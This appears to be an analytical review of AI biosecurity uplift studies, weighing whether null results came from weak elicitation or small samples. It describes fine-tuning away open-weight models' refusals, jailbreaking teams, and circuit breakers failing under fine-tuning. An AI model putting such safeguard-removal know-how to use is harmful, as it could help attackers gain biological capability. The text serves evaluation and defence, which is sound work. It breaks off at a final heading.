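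OpenAI received 22 recommendations from its outside reviewers and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. It declined a request to use the model's best result from several attempts in every evaluation, because it expected little gain. That may be right, since this method had added only a few points on hacking challenges. But Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the model's maximum for reasons that include simple agent software and a small, incomplete set of training material. They did not test a tuned model inside an elaborate biology scaffold.

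OpenAI also had an interest in the answer because it wanted to release the model. The outside reviewers saw a draft, the results so far and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question the researchers. SecureBio's tests are a better check than the review because they involved the tuned model itself.

### The rival models that nobody tuned

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the tests, at least one of the three scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss did significantly better than all three, both before and after tuning.

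The researchers did not tune these rivals or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that "we are underestimating their true worst-case capabilities". The effect of this depends on the conclusion being drawn. Suppose, with invented scores, that tuned gpt-oss gets 60% on a test and an untuned rival gets 57%. gpt-oss then seems to advance what open-weight models can do by 3 points, but if the same tuning would have raised the rival to 62%, there was no advance. Underestimating the rivals therefore makes the release of gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was. This strengthens OpenAI's argument that the release added little, because the comparison was biased against that argument.

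The same scores are weaker evidence that rival models are safe, because OpenAI tested the rivals only in their ordinary form. In its follow-up comparisons, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were already competitive with the tuned gpt-oss in biology. If tuning and browsing helped them as much as they helped gpt-oss, the strongest open-weight system of August 2025 was a modified version of one of them, which OpenAI had not built or tested. The gain might also have been smaller, because a model that refuses less has less to gain from training that reduces refusals.

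Evidence from later open-weight models supports the same conclusion about refusals. RAND, a research institute, reported in 2026 that the models it tested were comparable to frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. But Steph Guerra, who led the work, describes getting information out of a model as "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack.

### Knowledge that a model never learned

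Refusals are easy to remove from a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a determined user can also add knowledge that the model never learned. The researchers, from the research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text. For the others, they first removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents in the collection. The filtered models did as well as the ordinary one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

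The researchers used WMDP to measure what the models knew about the missing subject, but they had to fix it first. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

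The flaw matters for any claim about fine-tuning, because training can teach a model patterns in how a test is written as well as the subject it covers. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. They trained models on deliberately false biology to make them more ignorant, but scores often went up. The researchers suspect the models learned cues for choosing answers, since false text could hardly have taught them true facts.

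They then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models' scores remained low. Methods that try to suppress knowledge after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The researchers also compared filtering directly with circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Circuit breaking initially produced scores as low as filtering did, but it soon stopped working under fine-tuning, even when the training text was encyclopedia articles unrelated to the subject.

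Two models can therefore have the same low score but very different elicitation gaps. If a model has learned the material but something prevents it from showing this, a little fine-tuning may raise its score, as it did with the password-locked models. Teaching a model material that was missing from its training takes far more fine-tuning. A tester has to try fine-tuning the model to tell these cases apart.

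This evidence has limits. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the models, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount in absolute terms. Anyone able to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps could easily continue for thousands more. The models were also small, weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and tested mainly on factual questions. A larger model might learn the missing subject faster because it could connect the new material to more of what it had already learned. Still, later work supports the main result for language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which filtering took orders of magnitude more computation to undo than other safeguards did.

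A model can also use knowledge it never learned if the information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage, so a search tool can supply what fine-tuning failed to teach. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passages, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model offers limited uplift in such cases, since the user could have searched for the same passage.

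OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. The halving made little visible difference: after the same training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose developers had not reduced those collections. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. A fact that appears in many documents will survive when a developer removes half of them, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on a subject and accepted the loss of some harmless ones. Wallace and colleagues tentatively concluded that an attacker could not quickly improve the model by restoring the text removed in the halving. They were less sure about the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out completely.

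Models trained on genetic sequences instead of language may be easier to change. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black improved an open genome model's predictions on a kind of data that its developers had left out. But the gain on sequences outside the training set was not statistically significant, and they think the actual misuse risk is most likely low because other public models already do better.

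O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific facts because these come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. It works less well for a general tendency, such as willingness to go along with a harmful request, because the tendency does not depend on any particular fact. Other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text does not reliably prevent such a tendency. Their explanation is speculative, but it fits what happened with gpt-oss, where a short round of training changed the model's willingness to answer, but a much more ambitious one could not raise its troubleshooting to expert level.

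### Who could do it

Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes little money or skill, and only one person has to do it, because anyone can then download the modified version and use it like any other model. Wallace and colleagues note that such versions of several open-weight models were already public in 2025. Even an unskilled user can therefore reach the helpful-only score of an open-weight model, and a null result that depends on refusals provides almost no information about misuse.

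Adding skill costs much more. The attacker in OpenAI's study has millions of dollars for computing and a team that knows how to train reasoning models. Good training material may be harder to get than computing time. Wallace and colleagues think a novice would lack the expertise to put together some of theirs. O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar view from WMDP, whose questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce even though they cover only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They add that nobody has worked out how the effort put into such material relates to the gain from training on it.

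OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, and a novice could not carry out this training. An organisation that could, such as a government with a weapons programme, probably already employs biologists, so it would gain less from a model's advice.

One weakness in that argument is that the person who trains the model need not be the person who misuses it. A well-funded group might publish a tuned model without intending any harm, and everyone else would then pay only for the download. Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous skill could be a by-product of training a model to be better at science in general, which many companies and universities have good reasons to do. If such a model were published, a student with a suitable computer could afford a gain that cost its first user a million dollars.

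### Why open weights keep the question open

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can see how people use it and step in. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports, for example, that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. When users run a model on their own machines, the developer cannot see what they train it to do or intervene. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists the fact that a released model cannot be recalled among the main difficulties in governing open weights.

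Open weights also help research on this question, because outsiders can fine-tune the model and check a developer's negative result, which they usually cannot do with a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that other researchers could study how removing part of the training data changes a model's behaviour and inner workings.

A negative result for an open-weight model has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss estimated what an attacker could have done with the methods and prices of mid-2025. As training gets cheaper, more people will be able to afford what OpenAI tried, and some may do it better, since published research will probably have improved the methods. If the cost of the same training halved every two years, to take an invented rate, a job that cost $1 million in 2025 would cost $125,000 in 2031.

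Most open-weight models have no estimate of how much fine-tuning adds in biology. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They proposed four evaluation practices for models that users can modify. One family met all four, and most met none.

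## Were the null results of 2023 and 2024 obtained with weak elicitation?

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI published the two best-known null results in this field. Each study compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Both used weaker elicitation than testers could manage today, but they also had too few participants to detect a moderate effect, which is a separate problem. No published study appears to have overturned either result by retesting the same model.

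### RAND's study of attack planning

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, put 45 researchers into 15 teams of three. Each team played an attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, and wrote a plan for a biological attack. The main comparison used 12 teams in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and a model called LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work.

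RAND's researchers withheld the real names of the two models they tested and said only that both were available in the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) states that RAND tested GPT-4, but RAND's report does not confirm this.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The final score combined the two kinds of feasibility:

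viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 2 on biology and 8 on operations gets a viability of 4, lower than the simple average of 5, because an attack needs both.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 below them. No plan scored in the scale's satisfactory range.

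Refusals clearly hindered the teams. LLM A declined to answer many detailed questions, and its users mostly went back to searching the internet. LLM B discussed the subject more readily, but its users lost time getting past its safeguards and checking its claims. If refusals had been hiding a large benefit, the teams using LLM B should have scored higher than those using LLM A, but they scored lower. With four teams per model, this is weak evidence that refusals don't fully explain the null result.

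After seeing teams struggle with refusals, Mouton and colleagues added a team skilled at jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. That team scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Walsh (2024) notes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this was almost double the average of the corresponding teams.

The chat logs suggest that better elicitation didn't produce this result. The team earned its biology score mainly by reading published papers carefully, and its central tactics didn't come from the model either. The experts also didn't formally discuss its plan, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have dropped the team's plan to second place.

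Two more teams had little experience with either biology or language models. Both had access to a model, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. No equally inexperienced team worked with the internet alone, so these scores can't show whether the models helped.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants. Fifty were experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose 25 experts and 25 students to use GPT-4 as well.

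Every participant worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

The students used the standard version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The experts used a helpful-only research version, which answered dangerous questions directly. Participants also received training in how to use language models, which covered asking for step-by-step work and for evidence, common jailbreaks, and the tendency of models to make things up. They could practise with the model and ask the staff questions.

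On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The model didn't save either group any time. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons.

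The experts gained more than three times as much as the students, but the study can't show how much of the difference came from removing refusals, because the experts also knew more biology and asked more detailed questions. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students also spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around the safeguards.

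The scoring may have hidden some of the model's help. Walsh explains that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. GPT-4 could therefore have improved most of an answer without raising its accuracy score.

### The test conditions compared

| Condition | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | GPT-4 from June 2023 (students); a research version of GPT-4 (experts) |
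| Refusals | Ordinary safeguards on both models | Ordinary safeguards for students; almost no refusals for experts |
| Training of users | Two-page guide to prompting and jailbreaking | Taught session, practice time and questions to staff |
| Tools for the model | None reported; users had a custom chat window | None; browsing and data analysis unavailable |
| Reasoning time | No built-in reasoning mode | No built-in reasoning mode; users learned to ask for step-by-step work |
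| Fine-tuning to add biology skill | None | None reported |
| Time for participants | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours |
| Sample size | 45 people in 15 teams, 12 of them in the main comparison | 100 people in four groups of 25 |

OpenAI left out tools for security reasons and acknowledged that browsing and data analysis "could non-trivially improve the usefulness of our models" in this setting. Mouton and colleagues said they had not examined fine-tuned models or models without safeguards. Neither study therefore tested the limit of what a 2023 model could do.

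### How much might better elicitation have added?

The strongest evidence that better elicitation would have found a larger effect concerns refusals. OpenAI's later work on gpt-oss showed that a model can go from 0% to above the expert score on written questions about biological threats, largely because it stops refusing. RAND's teams met refusals constantly, so their models could probably have given them more information than they did.

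It is less clear that the hidden knowledge would have improved the plans. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's expert group, which gained less than one point out of ten using a 2023 model that almost never refused.

The case that tools would have changed the results is weaker, even though a scaffold sharply raised the hacking score of GPT-4 Turbo, a model of the same generation. In biology, tools have helped most with sequence and database questions and little with troubleshooting. The participants in both studies could also already search the internet themselves.

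*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a Meta trial in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a way to search hundreds of preloaded scientific papers. Meta found no significant uplift. The model and exercise differed from those in OpenAI's study, and the trial could have missed a small effect. Still, the result shows that adding the tools missing from OpenAI's study doesn't reliably turn a null result into a positive one.

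Longer reasoning probably would not have changed the results for these models. The gains of 2 to 8 points on LAB-Bench came from models with a reasoning setting, which GPT-4 lacked, and OpenAI had already taught its participants to ask for step-by-step work.

There is also little evidence that fine-tuning would have added much skill, since it seems to have added little to gpt-oss. GPT-4 might have had more room to improve because its original training was less extensive. But nobody outside OpenAI could freely fine-tune it, so most attackers could not have improved it this way.

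Extra uplift would more plausibly have come from participants using the models better. The novices' LAB-Bench scores in the study by Zhang and colleagues suggest that unskilled users can miss much of what a model offers. In OpenAI's study, a small but notable share of the people with access to GPT-4 either never used it or used it without visiting any websites. OpenAI found no link between earlier experience with language models and accuracy, but the groups it compared were too small to rule one out.

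The typical participant in OpenAI's study finished in about three of the five hours allowed, and only 2 of the 100 ran out of time. More time might still have helped them, and Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for short time horizons as well as small samples. But RAND's teams had weeks and still got a null result.

### Weak elicitation or too few participants?

Weak elicitation and low statistical power can both produce a null result, but they have different remedies. A study with low power is unlikely to detect a real effect. Suppose a model adds 0.2 points to people's scores when they use it badly and 2 points when they use it well. If thousands of participants use it badly, the study will measure the 0.2 points precisely but won't show the other 1.8. If a different model adds 0.9 points, a small study may miss the effect even with good elicitation, and recruiting more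 people will reveal it.

RAND's study had low power because it compared only 12 teams. From its published figures, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the models runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8 on a nine-point scale. The study therefore can't exclude an average gain of 0.8, which would have been important. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about 1 point, and that confirming one of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. The usual rule, in which halving the effect quadruples the sample needed, gives a figure closer to 20. Mouton and colleagues also concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model, and this variation between teams made a modest effect hard to see.

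OpenAI's result depends even more on the statistics. If researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by luck, so OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, the threshold for each is 0.5%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction, but didn't specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

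Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 25 people in each group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.4 points in a single test. With a correction for ten comparisons, the gain would have to be about 1.9 points for the same chance of detection. The experts' measured gain was 0.88 points, well below both.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He says it guards against searching through data for any result that looks interesting, whereas the one obvious question in this study was whether the model makes people more accurate. His argument is persuasive for total accuracy, but would be less so if OpenAI had wanted to announce an effect on one of the many separate outcomes it measured.

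Two of his supporting points are weaker. Marcus notes that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so a slightly stronger group would tend to do better on all of them. He also notes that 4 of 25 experts with the model reached the level of concern on one task, against 1 of 25 without it. If the model had no effect, five successes would split at least that unevenly in its favour about one time in six. He acknowledges that the finding needs a larger study.

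The same answers from the same model count as a null result under one analysis and a positive result under another. Weak elicitation can't explain that difference, although it may well have reduced the measured gain. RAND's result is harder to explain because its slightly negative measured effect is consistent with unhelpful models, refusals that hid useful knowledge, or weaker teams being given a model by chance.

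Later studies have not settled the matter. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a larger study of a newer model before its release. People with limited scientific training planned attacks using either the model or a search engine, and one group planned without the model first, then revised its plans with it. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not biological ones.

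Small trials are also still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how well its developer's model and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, help novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The developer found no statistically significant difference in a small sample with one extreme result, and concluded that neither model materially helps novices. Finding no significant difference between the models is poor evidence for that conclusion, because both could help by a similar amount.

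### What the researchers said they were testing

Mouton and colleagues presented their study as an early test of the models that existed in summer 2023. Earlier work had mostly collected alarming answers from chatbots, and the study tested whether such answers gave attackers anything beyond what was already online. For that purpose, leaving the safeguards in place was reasonable, because most users would face them too. The researchers wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that an attacker with more time, skill or resources might do better.

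This defence is sound, but the report also makes the stronger claim that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of 2023 models. The study could observe that capability only through refusals and the work of a few teams. Walsh also objects to RAND's press release, which said that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although the study had measured only the quality of written plans.

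OpenAI described its evaluation as a possible "tripwire", a test that would signal when a model needed more caution and further study. The evaluation measured access to information, and OpenAI did not claim that it showed whether anyone could make a weapon. The company defended letting participants ignore GPT-4, since real attackers might wrongly dismiss it too.

OpenAI's stated purpose makes the strict correction hard to justify. The company noted that missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm, and that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms. Despite the null result, OpenAI interpreted its data as a sign that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats.

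Some later readers dropped these qualifications. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the early studies and concluded that getting information from current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with getting it from the internet. They noted the small samples and rightly pointed out that information is only one of many things an attacker needs. But they relied heavily on the lack of statistical significance, which can result either from a harmless model or from a study too small to detect harm.

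### Has anyone tested the same models again?

No published study appears to have repeated RAND's or OpenAI's comparison on the same model with better elicitation and found a significant benefit. The claim that weak elicitation caused either null result is therefore an inference from other models and tasks.

Of the null results, Meta's report of no significant uplift from the Llama 3 family has come closest to being re-examined. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) discussed a complex virology procedure with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that such models could already help a motivated user develop a biological weapon.

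If their assessment is right, Meta's null result did not mean that Llama lacked relevant knowledge. But they tested what a model can explain in conversation, whereas Meta tested whether teams with the model did better than teams with the internet. Both findings could be true if the teams with Llama didn't ask it the right questions, or if equally good guidance was available online. The conversations therefore don't overturn Meta's result, and they aren't direct evidence about the models in the RAND and OpenAI studies.

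Outsiders would struggle to run the missing test. They can't repeat RAND's study on the same models without knowing which ones it used. OpenAI restricted the research version of GPT-4 to vetted experts during its experiment, so only the company could repeat that part of the study. A repeat would also need the original conditions alongside the improved ones. If researchers gave GPT-4 better tools and recruited 1,000 people instead of 100, a significant result might come from the larger sample alone.

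## Does weak elicitation explain the null result of the 2025 laboratory trial?

RAND and OpenAI judged only written plans and answers. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, tested whether language models help novices with practical work in a biology laboratory. Its participants had much newer models and far more time than OpenAI's participants, but the trial also found no significant benefit on its main outcome. Weak elicitation probably hid some of the help the models could have given. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models often gave wrong advice and the trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate.

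### What the trial did and found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial of 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Each person worked independently in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

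Participants were given five tasks. They started by measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids, and producing a harmless virus. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Together, the tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked, and the people who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

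The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. The tasks were also harmless. Refusals, which had hampered RAND's teams, are therefore unlikely to explain this result.

| Task | Internet only (%) | With models (%) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78 | 82 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55 | 69 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
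| Molecular cloning (core) | 18 | 16 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12 | 18 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 10 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with access to models succeeded, compared with five who had only the internet. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

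The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where participants with models succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% with models, 63% without). That comparison is less reliable because people who drop out of one group may differ from people who drop out of the other.

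The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. At every step except the final one in cloning, a larger share of the group with models succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons aren't independent. Still, it suggests that the models helped people get started and get further, even if few finished.

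### What the pooled estimate covers

Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

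Both intervals show how uncertain the effect is under the elicitation that the trial tested, in which novices with a short course used ordinary models for eight weeks. They don't cover what a skilled user or a specialist tool would have got from the same models, and a larger trial would have narrowed the intervals without changing that. The researchers also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate of what models could do with more tools.

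Participants in the trial could also choose among several models and switch between them, so the estimate is an average over the models they chose. The researchers added GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so most of the work took place before the newest models were available.

### Signs that participants used the models poorly

All participants took a four-hour course on language models before the researchers assigned the groups. It covered prompting, using images and documents, and handling made-up answers. The course gave no examples from the tasks, so participants had to work out for themselves how to describe a failing cell culture or a cloning problem to a model.

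Participants used the models very differently. The group averaged 23 prompts a day, but total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model judge whether cells look healthy. That figure excludes Claude, whose data the researchers couldn't export in the same way, so some of them may have uploaded images there. It is also unclear how much images would have helped.

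Participants had no specialist biology scaffold. This matters most for molecular cloning, which requires the kind of sequence analysis that showed some of the largest gains from software in earlier tests. The researchers mention that newer systems such as Biomni Lab might reduce errors, but nobody has shown that one would have changed the trial's result.

One of the trial's co-authors argues in a post for METR that such trials may underestimate a model's real-world capability. A trial measures what a model can do together with how well people use it, and many people learn slowly. Other developers may also take months to build useful tools on top of a new model. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, for example, only five weeks before the trial began.

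This argument gives a reason to suspect a bias but no estimate of its size. The same co-author says nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials understate or overstate models' effect outside the laboratory. He or she still thinks the result suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. The trial's conditions may have been too favourable in some respects, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and let participants practise the tasks separately without combining them into one project.

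### Novices who score below their own models

The best evidence that novices leave a model's ability unused comes from a computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, which used several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to models roughly quadrupled the novices' odds of a correct answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. These models could therefore help novices a great deal to answer written questions.

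But the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%, even though the novices could have pasted in the questions and copied the answers. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3% and the models alone averaged 41.1%.

Part of the reason may be that novices relied on the models too little. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. About 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time and a novice working alone is right 5% of the time. A novice who always copies the model scores 50%, but one who replaces a random half of its answers with their own scores about 28%.

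The gap between 49.2% and 25.3% is probably larger than what better use could have recovered. Only ten people did the written tasks, and a novice can't know in advance which of several models will score best. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so a short course might not be enough to close the gap. Scale AI concludes from the study that the risk depends on how effectively people work with models as well as what the models can do.

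The lesson about deference may not apply in the laboratory. Copying the model is a good strategy when it is right much more often than the user, but a participant who follows its advice to use the wrong materials can lose several days. A written test also gives the model a question that an expert has already worked out, with the necessary details included. In the laboratory, a novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, decide which details matter and describe them to the model.

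### Heavier use did not predict success

The trial found no clear sign that participants who used the models more, or had more experience with them, did better. Such a pattern might be expected if weak elicitation were the main problem. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the comparison, neither the amount of text exchanged with the models nor the number of images predicted success. Participants who reported more previous experience with language models didn't do significantly better either.

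This evidence against weak elicitation is fairly thin. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for participants whose use was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between participants), with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73. If an average user had a 69% chance of success, a heavier user's chance could be anywhere from 61% to 86%, and the upper end would be a substantial benefit.

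Heavy use may also be a result of failure. A participant whose cells keep dying will ask more questions than one whose cells are growing well, which could hide a real benefit from asking. And the amount of text doesn't measure its quality, since a person can learn less from fifty vague questions than from one precise question. The finding therefore counts against the idea that people just needed to use the models more, but it doesn't rule out that using them better would have helped.

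Participants' opinions are also hard to interpret. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This pattern would appear if the models gave bad advice, or if participants never learned to get good advice from them. Video may also be a better way to learn a hand movement, in which case no prompt would have made the models as useful as video.

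### What the models got wrong

The conversations are stronger evidence that the models themselves were at fault. In cloning, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but they requested the right materials at a similar rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

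Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, examined how much weak elicitation affected the trial's result. They reconstructed participants' timelines from the trial's records, analysed their conversations with the models and checked their laboratory notebooks. They began with a part of the cloning task that needs no hands-on skill, in which participants had to select suitable pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a method for joining them. Both choices can be worked out from the sequences alone, so they expected a model to give correct advice if the user supplied enough information.

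The trial's original figures seemed to show that almost everyone had passed this stage. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to make the right plasmids. If those 56 had the right plan, most failures must have happened at the laboratory bench.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones, and some then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each participant had actually used in their last attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong combination, and another 4 had used the right combination with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked:

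success at the bench, original figures = 12 / 56 ≈ 21%

success at the bench, corrected figures = 12 / 29 ≈ 41%

So about half the people who attempted the task had failed before their hands-on skill could matter. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as a maximum, because nobody knows whether the other 31 would have succeeded with the right plan. People who chose correctly may have been more careful generally, and so better at the bench.

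As a rough estimate, if all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That would have raised the success rate of the group with models to 32%, compared with 18% for the internet-only group. The result for the trial's main outcome, completing all three core tasks, might still have been null. If the number who completed all three had also doubled, from 4 to about 8, the difference from the internet-only group's 5 would still not have been statistically significant.

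Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. This supports the case for weak elicitation, because if a model's advice depends heavily on the prompt, a better prompt could have improved the advice without any change to the model.

Wrong advice therefore doesn't by itself show that a model lacked an ability. A model may choose the wrong pieces of DNA because the user described the sequences instead of providing them, because it was reading thousands of letters without software, or because it couldn't solve the problem at all. A better prompt would correct the first kind of error and a sequence tool would correct the second, so both would count as weak elicitation. Only the third kind, which would persist even with better prompts and tools, is a limit of the model itself.

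### How much did the trial's size matter?

Only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had expected. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would succeed. With those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion study predicted rates of 12% and 27%.

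The researchers calculated afterward that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, or an increase to about 17%. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the smaller increase would require about 315 people per group, four times as many as the trial had.

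The result is still some evidence against a large effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the group with models would have had fewer successes than the other group only about 8% of the time, and if they had tripled the odds, only about 1% of the time. A modest benefit remains quite possible, which agrees with the pooled estimate.

Weak elicitation can also make a trial with low power even less likely to detect a benefit. If skilled use of the models would have tripled the odds of success, but the participants got only enough help to double them, the trial's chance of detecting a benefit would have fallen from 73% to 36%.

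### How much does elicitation explain?

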